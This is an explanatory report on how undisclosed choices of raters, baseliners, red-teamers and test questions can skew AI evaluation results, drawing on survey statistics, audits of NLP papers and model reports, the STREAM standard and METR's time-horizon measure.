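# Undisclosed sampling choices in AI evaluations, red-teaming panels and expert surveys

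## What is a sampling choice, and how can it change a finding?

A sampling choice is a decision about which people or tasks a study draws its evidence from, out of all those it could have used. Research on AI systems depends on these choices because nobody can put every possible question to a chatbot or ask every specialist what they expect of the technology. Evaluators, the researchers and companies who test AI systems, therefore draw general conclusions from a sample, and a different sample might have led them to a different conclusion.

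The people sampled in these studies include raters, who judge or label a model's output, and baseliners, who take the same test as the model and whose scores serve as the human baseline. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of whether AI models can do easy things reliably, had four people attempt each of 315 short puzzles. A company that hires thirty security specialists to coax a model into writing malicious software has sampled red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model behave badly in order to find flaws. Researchers who email people with recent conference papers to ask when AI will match human abilities have sampled experts. Studies also sample tasks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for language models, and they treat the questions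 in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible ones. Their example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME does not predict how the model would cope with larger numbers.

A short summary of such a study usually describes the participants only as "humans", "outside testers" or "experts". Readers may well assume that these people were a representative sample, or the best available.

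### From the target population to the published result

Survey statisticians have terms for the steps between a population and the people who respond to a survey. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) lay them out in *balance*, their guide to a software package for correcting biased samples. The target population is everyone the finding concerns. The sampling frame is the list or pool that the researchers draw from. They pick a sample from the frame, and some of that sample respond. At each step, the group can become less like the target population.

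Suppose a developer announces that its model diagnoses skin conditions better than doctors do. "Doctors" could mean dermatologists, family doctors or everyone licensed to practise medicine. Unless the developer specifies which, nobody can tell how far the sample differs from the target population. Large studies can have the same problem. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) describes a Dutch survey that about 170,000 people completed online in six weeks in 2006. The survey had no defined target population because anyone could take part.

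The developer also needs a frame, which may be a contractor's list of doctors who have signed up for online piecework. That list leaves out every doctor who is too busy or too senior to want such work. A reader told only that "60 licensed doctors" took part can't tell what list they came from. The standard cautionary example of a poor frame is the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll. The magazine polled 10 million Americans drawn from its own readership, telephone lists and club membership lists, received about 2.4 million replies, and predicted a decisive victory for Alfred Landon over Franklin Roosevelt. The lists had missed many poorer voters, and Roosevelt won easily.

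Selection criteria determine which people or items in the frame are included. The developer might require doctors to pass a screening quiz and leave the quiz out of its model report, the document in which it describes the model's tests and results. Criteria for tasks can matter as much. Kelly and colleagues kept a candidate puzzle only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then removed the puzzles that fewer than three of the four people had solved, and removed more after a quality audit found faults such as ambiguity or wrong reference answers. The remaining 136 puzzles, with three variants each, make up the 544 questions of the test. People had answered correctly 80.3% of the time on the 315 candidates and 90.8% of the time on the 136 that remained. Nobody answered the puzzles again, so the human score rose by about ten points because of which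 puzzles were kept.

People also decide whether to take part. A low fee or a long session will put off some doctors more than others, and an announcement that gives only the number who finished leaves out how many declined. Sarig and colleagues note that later research traced most of the *Literary Digest* error to who chose to respond rather than to the lists, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to post their ballots back. To follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, developers must disclose any feature of recruitment that was likely to bias a human baseline significantly.

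Once the answers are in, the developer may exclude doctors who finished suspiciously fast. This is ordinary data cleaning, but it raises the doctors' average if the fast ones were careless and lowers it if they were good, and readers cannot tell which from the final average alone. Finally, the developer chooses which results to publish. If it compared its model with doctors on five sets of photographs and reports only the two on which the model won, readers do not know the denominator, which is the total number of comparisons made.

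### How non-response shifts a result

Bethlehem gives a formula for the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who do not. Let Y be a person's answer and ρ the probability that this person responds. Then, on average over many repetitions of the survey and to a close approximation,

respondents' mean − population mean = Cov(ρ, Y) / ρ̄

where ρ̄ is the mean response probability and Cov(ρ, Y) is the covariance, a measure of how far ρ and Y rise and fall together. The formula holds for a random sample in which some people refuse, and equally for an open web survey in which all the respondents select themselves.

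Suppose 10% of AI researchers think a particular danger is urgent, and they respond to a survey about it at a rate of 30%, while other researchers respond at 10%. If 1,000 researchers receive the survey, 100 hold the view and 30 of them answer, while 90 of the other 900 answer. Of the 120 responses, 30 express the view, so the survey's estimate is 25%. The formula gives the same error. The mean response probability is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.12. The covariance is the mean of ρ times Y, 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, minus the product of the two means, 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.012, which leaves 0.018. Dividing that by 0.12 gives 0.15, the 15-point difference between the true 10% and the estimated 25%.

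Inviting more people does not reduce the 15-point error. With 100,000 invitations, the researchers get 12,000 responses, 3,000 of them expressing the view, so the result is still 25%. The margin of error shrinks from about eight points either way with 120 responses to less than one with 12,000, which makes the result look more precise, but that margin covers only random variation in who is sampled.

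Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found this in national surveys about Covid-19, in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*. The Delphi-Facebook survey, which recruited Facebook users, collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with a first vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, compared with official counts. An Axios-Ipsos poll, which recruited about 1,000 respondents per wave by post from a national address list, was off by 4.2 points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that, for April 2021, a simple random sample of fewer than ten people would have been about as accurate as the Delphi-Facebook survey.

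Their version of the formula is exact for any single survey. It gives the error as the product of the correlation between responding and the answer, the standard deviation of the answers, and √((N − n)/n), where N is the size of the population and n is the number of responses. The last factor is why even a weak correlation can produce a large error. With roughly 255 million American adults and 250,000 responses, it is about 32. If half of all adults have had a dose, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a correlation of just 0.01 produces an error of 16 percentage points.

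*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an early version of the study, objects that this framework ignores survey errors other than sampling bias and does not help anyone judge whether a survey is fit for tracking trends. The objection affects how much of the 17-point error to attribute to who answered, but the estimate was still wrong. The trend was wrong too, since the error had grown from a few points in January.

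A low response rate does not bias a survey's results if people's likelihood of responding is uncorrelated with their answers. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies in which response rates had very little correlation with measured bias. It also cites two polls, with response rates of 25% and 50%, whose results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons. But it reports that surveys overstate volunteering because people who do volunteer work are more likely to respond. This difference persists within demographic groups, so the usual statistical adjustments cannot remove the bias.

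A low response rate increases the largest possible bias. Bethlehem puts this maximum at the standard deviation of the answers times √(1/ρ̄ − 1), where ρ̄ is the response rate. That is 0.65 standard deviations for a survey with a 70% response rate, and 8.61 for the Dutch web survey if its target was all Dutch adults. On a yes-or-no question, the survey with a 70% response rate could be off by up to 33 percentage points. The limit for the Dutch survey exceeds 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any error.

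### Four states of disclosure

A researcher who knew the two response rates in the worked example could correct the error by weighting. Counting each holder of the view 1/0.3 times and everyone else 1/0.1 times turns the 30 responses into 100 and the 90 into 900, which restores the true 10%. In practice nobody knows those rates, so researchers weight by age, sex or education and hope that these are adequate substitutes. Any such correction requires information about how the sample came about. Whether an outsider has that information depends on which of four things happened to it.

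The evaluators may never have disclosed the choice. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers in which people judged long texts written by language models, and found no information about the recruitment platform in 65% of them. Papers that omit some details may still report others. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that researchers frequently report their recruitment strategy but omit details such as training and pay.

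A sampling choice may be reported only in an appendix. Mei and colleagues found that 20% of the papers they read put all their details of human evaluation there. A choice reported this way is disclosed, so it is wrong to call it hidden, even if most readers never see it.

A sampling choice may also be disclosed at first and then left out when people repeat the result. The Delphi-Facebook survey team had said that the survey was meant for comparing places, times and groups, and that readers should treat its point estimates with caution. Bradley and colleagues observe that the team later reported point estimates of vaccine uptake in its own publications.

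Lastly, the evaluators may not have the information to disclose. People who run an open web survey cannot tell how likely any given person was to come across it and fill it in, so they can only state that this likelihood is unknown.

Disclosure matters more than breadth, because a narrow sample can be sound if the evaluators describe it and keep their claim equally narrow. Kelly and colleagues deliberately built a narrow test and published their rules for choosing puzzles. Readers can therefore see that the human score of 90.8% comes from puzzles that were kept partly because people could solve them, and that it doesn't estimate how well people do on simple puzzles in general. Published rules also let people test whether a choice affected the result. Kelly and colleagues required three out of four people to solve a puzzle, which might have let in some that are hard for humans, so they repeated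 their analysis on the 86 puzzles that all four had solved. Their main measure was the gap between how often a model succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time. Across 18 models, this gap ranged from 7.0 to 80.6 percentage points on the 86 puzzles and from 7.6 to 80.1 on the full set, so the cut-off made almost no difference. If they had described the puzzles only as "easy for people", no outsider could have run that check, even if the sample was just as good.

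### Representative samples and top-tier samples

Bethlehem remarks that people often use "representative" loosely, to mean vaguely that a sample is good. Strictly, a representative sample mirrors the target population, including its weak performers. A top-tier sample consists of the strongest people the evaluators can find, and they use it to test whether a model can match the best.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging how close AI has come to general human ability by comparing models with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Each model would be placed by the percentage of that sample it outperforms. The paper adds that even a model in the 99th percentile on every ability would need further scrutiny, because any practical sample is unlikely to capture the full scope of what humans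 can do. If one adult in 100,000 has some rare skill, a random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 1% chance of including anyone with it.

A sample chosen for expertise also can't replace a representative one. A panel of mathematics medallists doesn't show what share of adults a model beats, and a poll of a field's most cited researchers doesn't establish what the field believes, though it may be useful as a forecast. Similarly, the developer's screening quiz is a sensible way to find excellent doctors, but it can make a sample of doctors less typical. The claim "better than doctors" therefore has no clear meaning until the developer specifies whether it wanted excellent doctors or typical ones.

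### Claims of existence, rate and absence

How much the choice of sample matters also depends on the kind of claim. One sound case is enough to show that something exists. If a red-teamer gets a model to write working malicious software, the model can write it, regardless of who the red-teamer was or how the company found them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial puzzle. Kelly and colleagues went looking for puzzles that models fail, but that does not weaken this finding. The finding does depend on the question being clear and the reference answer being right, which they had checked by hand.

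A rate depends on how the sample was chosen. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the models' wrong answers to errors of visual perception. But 316 of their 544 questions contain an image, and they included a question only if at least one model got it wrong. A different mix of questions would change that percentage, and estimating the rate in everyday use would require a random sample of what people ask.

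Claims that something is absent are the hardest to support with a sample. Suppose red-teamers make 300 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model and all 300 fail. Even if those attempts were a random sample of everything that users will later try, the result would be compatible with a success rate of 1%, because at that rate all 300 attempts would still fail about one time in twenty. But the attempts are not a random sample. Bethlehem cites the condition that the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson set out in 1952 for an unbiased estimate, which is that every member of the population must have a known probability of selection above zero. If nobody on the panel speaks Yoruba or knows any virology, the attacks that only such a person would think of have zero probability of selection, and another thousand attempts by the same panel would not change that.

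## How often are selection criteria left out?

Outsiders can spot gaps like these only if evaluators explain how they put the panel or test together. Six audits from 2025 and 2026 help show how often they do. Four cover academic papers, one covers three companies' model reports, and one covers a public collection of about 102,000 test results. Language-processing researchers usually state how many people judged a model's output, but they name the platform those people came from in only about a third of papers, and state who was eligible in fewer. The evidence on companies is thinner, and its most striking percentages are not about sampling.

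### Raters in language-processing papers

Mei and colleagues made the most detailed count, starting with 9,172 papers published from 2023 to 2025 in five computational linguistics conference series. A keyword search, followed by a vote among three language models, left 1,891 papers in which people seemed to have judged long texts written by a model. The researchers drew 356 of these from 2024 and 2025, discarded 72 that did not fit, and read the other 284 in full. Five coders checked the papers against a list of 20 details that readers need to interpret or repeat an evaluation. They coded leniently, giving a paper credit for any information on a point, so one fact about the raters, such as their level of education, counted as demographic information.

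| Detail | Share of papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Number of outputs rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Any demographic information about raters | 71% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure the quality of ratings | 22% |
| Rules on who could take part | 14% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

None of the papers contained a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The number of outputs rated ranged from 10 to 23,040.

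The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details. Five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20. Because some details do not apply to every study, Mei and colleagues expect that most papers could report 15 or 16. By that standard, the median paper reported a little under half of what it could have.

The 14% figure for eligibility rules needs careful interpretation because the coders looked for such rules only in papers that named a recruitment platform. About 40% of those papers stated a restriction on who could take part. The rest identified the sampling frame but not the selection criteria.

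Of the papers that gave some information about the raters' background, half used people whom the authors described as domain experts, 31% used students, and 13% used the papers' own authors. These come to about 35%, 22% and 9% of all the papers, and the groups may overlap. The coders accepted the authors' use of the word "expert". They copied out each description of expertise, but the audit doesn't include a count of how many descriptions mentioned a degree, a profession or years of experience. Readers therefore can't tell how many of these people a specialist would recognise as an expert.

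The 9% figure for papers that used authors as raters is a minimum, because some of the papers that gave no information about raters may also have used authors. Authors who rate outputs usually know which ones came from the system they hope will win, unless they hide the labels from themselves. Mei and colleagues disclose that their audit's coders were also among its authors, but they were judging other people's papers and had no system of their own in the comparison.

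The audit's own sample was uneven. The researchers meant to take about a fifth of the eligible papers from each conference, but they took 135 of the 177 from one conference's 2024 edition and 70 of the 351 from its 2025 edition. They explain in a footnote that they had first planned a larger study and had not randomised the order of the papers. They also had a language model code all 1,891 papers, and its coding showed similar reporting rates from year to year. However, the model's answers about recruitment platforms matched the human coders' only 71% of the time, below the researchers' threshold for using them.

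The human coders did not always agree either. On five papers that everyone coded, the three junior coders matched the consensus of the two lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.51, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Later in the paper, a paragraph that Mei and colleagues offer as a template for other researchers gives 73% and 0.54 instead. Errors on this scale could change any single percentage, but they would have to be very one-sided to overturn the result on platforms. If the true share of papers naming a platform were 50% instead of 35%, the coders would have had to miss the platform in 30% of the papers that named one.

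### Why another audit found recruitment details in 90% of cases

Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers in the same field, published between 2018 and 2025. They found information on recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks, which looks incompatible with the 35% figure.

Much of the gap between the two audits probably comes from their different questions. Mei and colleagues looked for a platform or channel, such as Prolific, Upwork or a call for volunteers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues asked what kind of people did the work, and accepted "crowdworkers", "authors" or any other specified group, such as students or colleagues. A paper stating that three colleagues rated the outputs would pass the second test but probably not the first. Mei and colleagues call their own estimates conservative because they gave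 credit for any information. That description fits demographics better than platforms, since a team that used its own staff had no platform to name. The two audits suggest that most authors identify a broad type of rater and a minority identify the pool. Neither audit required authors to explain why they chose those particular raters over others.

The 90.4% may also be too high. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms that included "crowdsourcing", "Prolific", "expert annotation" and "student worker". Papers that mentioned the source of their raters in the title or abstract were therefore more likely to enter the sample. The researchers acknowledge that their rates may be optimistic for this reason. They compared their papers with a random sample of 3,000 from the same conferences, of which 1,085 involved human annotation. Where the two groups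 differed significantly, the differences averaged 5.2 percentage points and went in both directions.

Coding was difficult here too. To check Gemini's work, 12 researchers coded 72 tasks by hand. Two people coding independently chose the same recruitment category 66% of the time and the same level of expertise 52% of the time. Gemini matched the final agreed answers at similar rates, 59% and 53%. These figures come from relatively clear papers. The researchers had dropped 20 of their 61 candidate papers because they could not settle how many tasks a paper contained or because it contained too many difficult ones. They attribute much of the disagreement to incomplete or ambiguous descriptions in the papers. An ordinary reader is unlikely to learn whether the raters had high, medium or mixed expertise from text on which two trained readers disagree.

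Researchers gave more specific information less often, describing raters' training in 18.7% of tasks and their command of the language in 24.0%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues give the example of a study of AI-written poetry, whose findings may depend heavily on how well the judges know the language. They also found that, throughout the period, researchers left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often when people evaluated a model's output than when people built a dataset. Those evaluations directly support claims about how good a model is.

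Both audits cover only computational linguistics. For medicine, Mei and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Awasthi and colleagues in *npj Health Systems* as showing that human evaluation of language models in healthcare lacks proper standardisation. That criticism is broader than missing recruitment details, and it does not give a rate to compare with the 35% or the 90.4%.

### Human baselines for questions about images

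Reporting is even poorer for the people models are compared with in vision tests. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the papers behind 101 benchmarks that ask models questions about images. These were all such benchmarks in VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing these models, as of January 2026. A language model helped find the relevant passages, and the researchers checked every entry by hand.

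Of the 101 papers, 52 had no human baseline. Of the 49 that had one, 28 gave the human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit for the participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

Kang and colleagues point out that this is a gap in documentation and that the original studies may have been careful. They also ran into its practical consequences when they put questions from ten benchmarks to participants recruited through Prolific. Three of those benchmarks had a published human score. When participants saw the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked, they came within two points of the published score on one benchmark and fell short by 13 and 38 points on the other two.

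The comparison is rough because Kang and colleagues used 96 questions from each benchmark and offered only two answers to each. They also fixed the size of the image on the screen, which may have made small details impossible to see. Differences in the participants could also have contributed. Nobody can separate these explanations when the original researchers haven't reported who took part and under what conditions.

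### How benchmark authors chose their questions

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers published no later than 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A team of 29 specialists classified how each benchmark's questions were chosen.

In this review, convenience sampling means taking questions from datasets that were readily available. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3% relied on it exclusively and another 27.0% combined it with other methods, so 39.3% used it at least partly. In their recommendations, however, Bean and colleagues write that 27.0% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, which leaves out the 12.3% that used nothing else and understates the practice by almost a third.

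Both numbers measure what benchmark authors did, not how often they failed to disclose it. The reviewers learned what they did largely from what the authors had written. A convenience sample can also suit a narrow claim, such as the claim that a model can pass the exam the questions came from.

Many authors used more than one method. In 55.2% of the benchmarks, they at least partly used targeted sampling, which means they listed the kinds of question they wanted and picked examples to cover them. In 46.2%, they filtered a larger set by fixed rules. They chose at least some questions at random from a defined set in 17.1%, and used only this method in 7.0%. Only random selection meets Horvitz and Thompson's condition that every question have a known chance of selection. At most about one benchmark in six therefore offers a sound statistical basis for estimating how a model would do on the wider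 set of questions it is meant to represent.

Bean and colleagues' percentages are approximate. A second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, and agreement between reviewers averaged 0.52 on a scale that corrects for chance. Some eligible benchmarks probably never reached a human reviewer, because a language model had already helped cut the candidate papers from 2,189 to 522. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published only on their own websites.

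### What the STREAM standard requires

AI companies publish many of their safety tests in model reports, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most specific standard for judging these. It draws on consultations with 23 outside experts, some of them at AI companies. Each of its 28 criteria has a minimum for partial credit and a longer list of requirements for full credit. Three of the criteria deal directly with samples.

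| Sample | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People in a human baseline | Their number and qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How they were recruited, and any feature of recruitment likely to cause bias |
| People who grade answers | Their qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Their number and how they were recruited |
| Test questions | The number used | If the developer used only part of a test, the size of the whole and how it chose the part |

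A developer can therefore earn partial credit for a human baseline without mentioning recruitment. Full credit takes only a few sentences. In the paper's invented example, the developer describes 15 experts by field and experience, says it found them through an existing network, referrals and messages to researchers with recent papers, and warns that 13 of the 15 worked in the United States.

The developer must put these details in the model report. A baseline described only in the paper that introduced the test earns no credit, because the standard is meant to give readers the evidence in one place. A failing grade can therefore mean that a detail was published elsewhere. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can share it with an independent body, which then confirms this in the report.

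### Three model reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all helped to write the STREAM standard, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports between April and June 2025, before the standard existed.

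Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so only 23 count in the comparison. For 16 of these, at least one company met the minimum on one or more tests, and for 8 of the 16, at least one company earned full credit. No company met the other 7 on any test. Results for individual tests were lower. OpenAI partly or fully met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

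These totals include many details unrelated to sampling, such as the exact model version and the number of test runs, so they do not by themselves show how often the companies left out selection criteria. Reed and colleagues also describe some individual cases, which are more informative on this point.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version than the model. The human scores were public, but readers of Google's report would have had to know where to find them.

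None of the three companies printed an example question for any of its tests. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but a reader could not tell whether they asked for simple facts or for plans, or how much of the weapon-making process they covered. Reed and colleagues suggest that the companies may have feared revealing dangerous information or letting test questions leak into the training data of future models. They recommend printing one question with the sensitive parts blacked out, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study.

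Reed and colleagues sent their grades to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalizing the grades. Two of the researchers had graded most of the tests independently, but only one made the first assessment of Google's report. The researchers accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of the grades.

The reports Reed and colleagues chose probably make the industry's reporting look more detailed than it is. They picked companies whose reports were among the most detailed, because some others had published no report on their leading models or too little information to compare. The findings are also dated, since all three companies have released newer models, and even in 2025 Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

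### A monitor of 5,816 models

A more recent project covers far more models but has less to do with sampling. For *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built a public monitor that collects results from leaderboards, testing tools and volunteers, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of results lack at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test.

For most tests, that figure covers only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests in which a model carries out tasks as an agent, the monitor also checks for an evaluation plan and its limits. The calculation does not include which people or questions the evaluators chose, so 96.5% does not measure unreported selection.

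Ghosh and colleagues also measured how fully each benchmark is documented, using 28 fields such as goals, scoring and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of this information. But the monitor takes much of it from a separate set of automatically generated records, and it had matched only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to a record, so the median benchmark almost certainly had none. Its empty fields may reflect what the monitor failed to find, and the missing information may well be in the benchmark's paper. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the gaps belong to the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. The gaps do show what a reader of those sources would find, but they are weak evidence about what benchmark authors disclosed.

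They also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, so readers had no second result that might reveal an unusual choice of questions or settings. When several organisations did report the same measure, their scores differed by more than the monitor's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. In 180 pairings that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers supplied none of the basic run settings, while the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average.

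### Unreported samples and bad samples

An unreported sample may still be a good one. A team that recruited 40 specialists at random but forgot to describe how would get the same mark from these audits as a team that recruited three friends and chose not to report it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues explicitly decline to treat missing information as evidence that a practice was absent. Conversely, *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a developer can satisfy its standard with a badly flawed test, as long as the report contains enough information for outsiders to see the flaws.

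The omission rates don't show how often results were wrong. To learn how much an undisclosed choice changed a result, researchers would have to obtain the missing details or repeat the study with different people or questions. None of the six audits did this for the way participants or questions were selected. Kang and colleagues came closest, but they varied how people viewed the images, not which people took part.

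None of the audits counts how often evaluators fail to report how they selected a red-teaming panel or the experts in a survey about AI. STREAM excludes red-teaming because red-teaming methods call for additional reporting rules, and Reed and colleagues kept the same exclusion. Of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues audited, 26 cover safety and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but the audit examines the people who judged the outputs, who may not be the people who attacked the model.

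## Who are the humans that AI systems are compared with?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published enough about its human baseline for outsiders to work out how timing different people would have changed the result. It rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's newest estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that cites The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A task that takes a newcomer a week may take the person who wrote the code a day, so the one-week figure depends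 on whom METR timed, and the doubling time may too.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came mostly from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Another 66 were single steps that take seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. The other seven were machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench test.

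People attempted most of the tasks under timed conditions. The researchers usually set a task's length at the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. They assigned eight hours to each RE-Bench problem, the time people had to do as well as they could. They estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks themselves.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its results:

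p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task and t is the task's length in human time. Each model has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the time horizon. β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, had a predicted success rate of 50% on 59-minute tasks (its time horizon) and 80% on tasks of around 15 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 1, which reduces the formula to p = h/(h + t). On that curve, the model completes about 20% of four-hour tasks.

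Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months. Human performance affects the calculation only through the pass marks on some tasks and through t, whose values are the same for every model.

### Who the baseliners were

Kwa and colleagues describe their baseliners as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR's own employees supplied the times for the very short tasks.

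METR found the other baseliners primarily "via the professional network of METR employees", according to the HCAST paper (Rein, Becker and colleagues, 2025), as quoted by Nathan Witkin in *Against the METR graph*. These 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each.

METR has therefore disclosed its sampling frame, but not where most readers will look. The web page with the current chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has an entry on the humans the task lengths are based on. The entry covers their professions, universities and years of experience but doesn't mention the network. Witkin also objects that METR's announcements described the tasks by how long they take "humans", as if the times held for people in general.

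It is unclear whether this pool makes the recorded times too short or too long. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the times too short for typical engineers. But baseliners had less background knowledge of each task than an employee would, which would make the times too long. According to Witkin, the HCAST team acknowledged that some people received tasks only loosely related to their expertise. In recordings of 50 attempts, Kwa and colleagues found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a network connection. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

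### Attempts that failed

Baseliners often failed, and their failed attempts don't count towards a task's length. Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. They give the total number of attempts as 558 in one passage, about 460 in another and 454 in an appendix, so the success rate was between 51% and 63%.

METR gives two reasons for leaving out human baseliners' failed attempts. Estimating how success depends on time spent would have required many more attempts at each task. METR also thought that many failures had causes that do not apply to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. Its payment scheme added to these failures, because a baseliner who was stuck could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to another task.

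Discarding failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in two hours, and the others give up after five. METR would record the task as taking two hours. Kwa and colleagues accept that this bias leads them to underestimate what models can do, and that it is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis published on 29 November, estimates that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

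Counting the failures, the same method gives the baseliners a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the payment scheme made this figure artificially low, and they don't treat it as comparable with a model's horizon.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how unstable a direct comparison with these people would be. It measures a model's horizon by the point where the model's success curve meets the humans' curve. For Claude Opus 4.5, the result was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. That would drop to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. The post warns against reading much into the larger number and concludes that the comparison needs better human baselines.

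### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues ran one small test of how much the choice of people matters. They took five real problems from one of METR's own software projects, split one in two, and recorded how long the project's maintainers took to fix them. They also gave problems to outside contractors from their pool of baseliners. Maintainers graded the solutions from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning they could accept the work unchanged and 0.25 meaning it needed minor corrections first. Kwa and colleagues reported times from both groups for four problems.

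| Problem | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's grade | Best model's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. One of them had not produced acceptable work after 113 minutes, and the contractor on problem 9-2 worked on a slightly different version.

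The researchers also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the problems. The models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but their results were roughly consistent with the contractors' times. For example, all three models almost always failed problem 11. A model with a horizon of half an hour or more should usually manage a five-minute task, but failure is much less surprising if the task takes 93 minutes.

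METR concludes that a time horizon better reflects the work of someone new to a project, such as a recent hire or freelance contractor, than that of an experienced employee. Witkin argues from the same table that employers mostly give work to people who already know how to do it, so the maintainers are the proper comparison and METR's human times are inflated, possibly by a lot.

Applying the full factor of 5 to 18 to METR's chart would go too far, because much of the maintainers' advantage came from already knowing the code they were fixing. METR designed its HCAST tasks to need little background, so insiders should gain less on them. The test also covers only four problems in a single project, three of which took a maintainer five minutes. It shows that the choice of people can change a measured task length more than tenfold, but it doesn't provide a correction for the other tasks.

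### What a constant error does to a forecast

Suppose METR's times were too long by the same factor for every task. Dividing them all by that factor would divide every model's horizon by it too. On a logarithmic chart the whole line would move down without changing its slope, and models would reach any given horizon later. The delay is

delay = doubling time × log₂(error factor)

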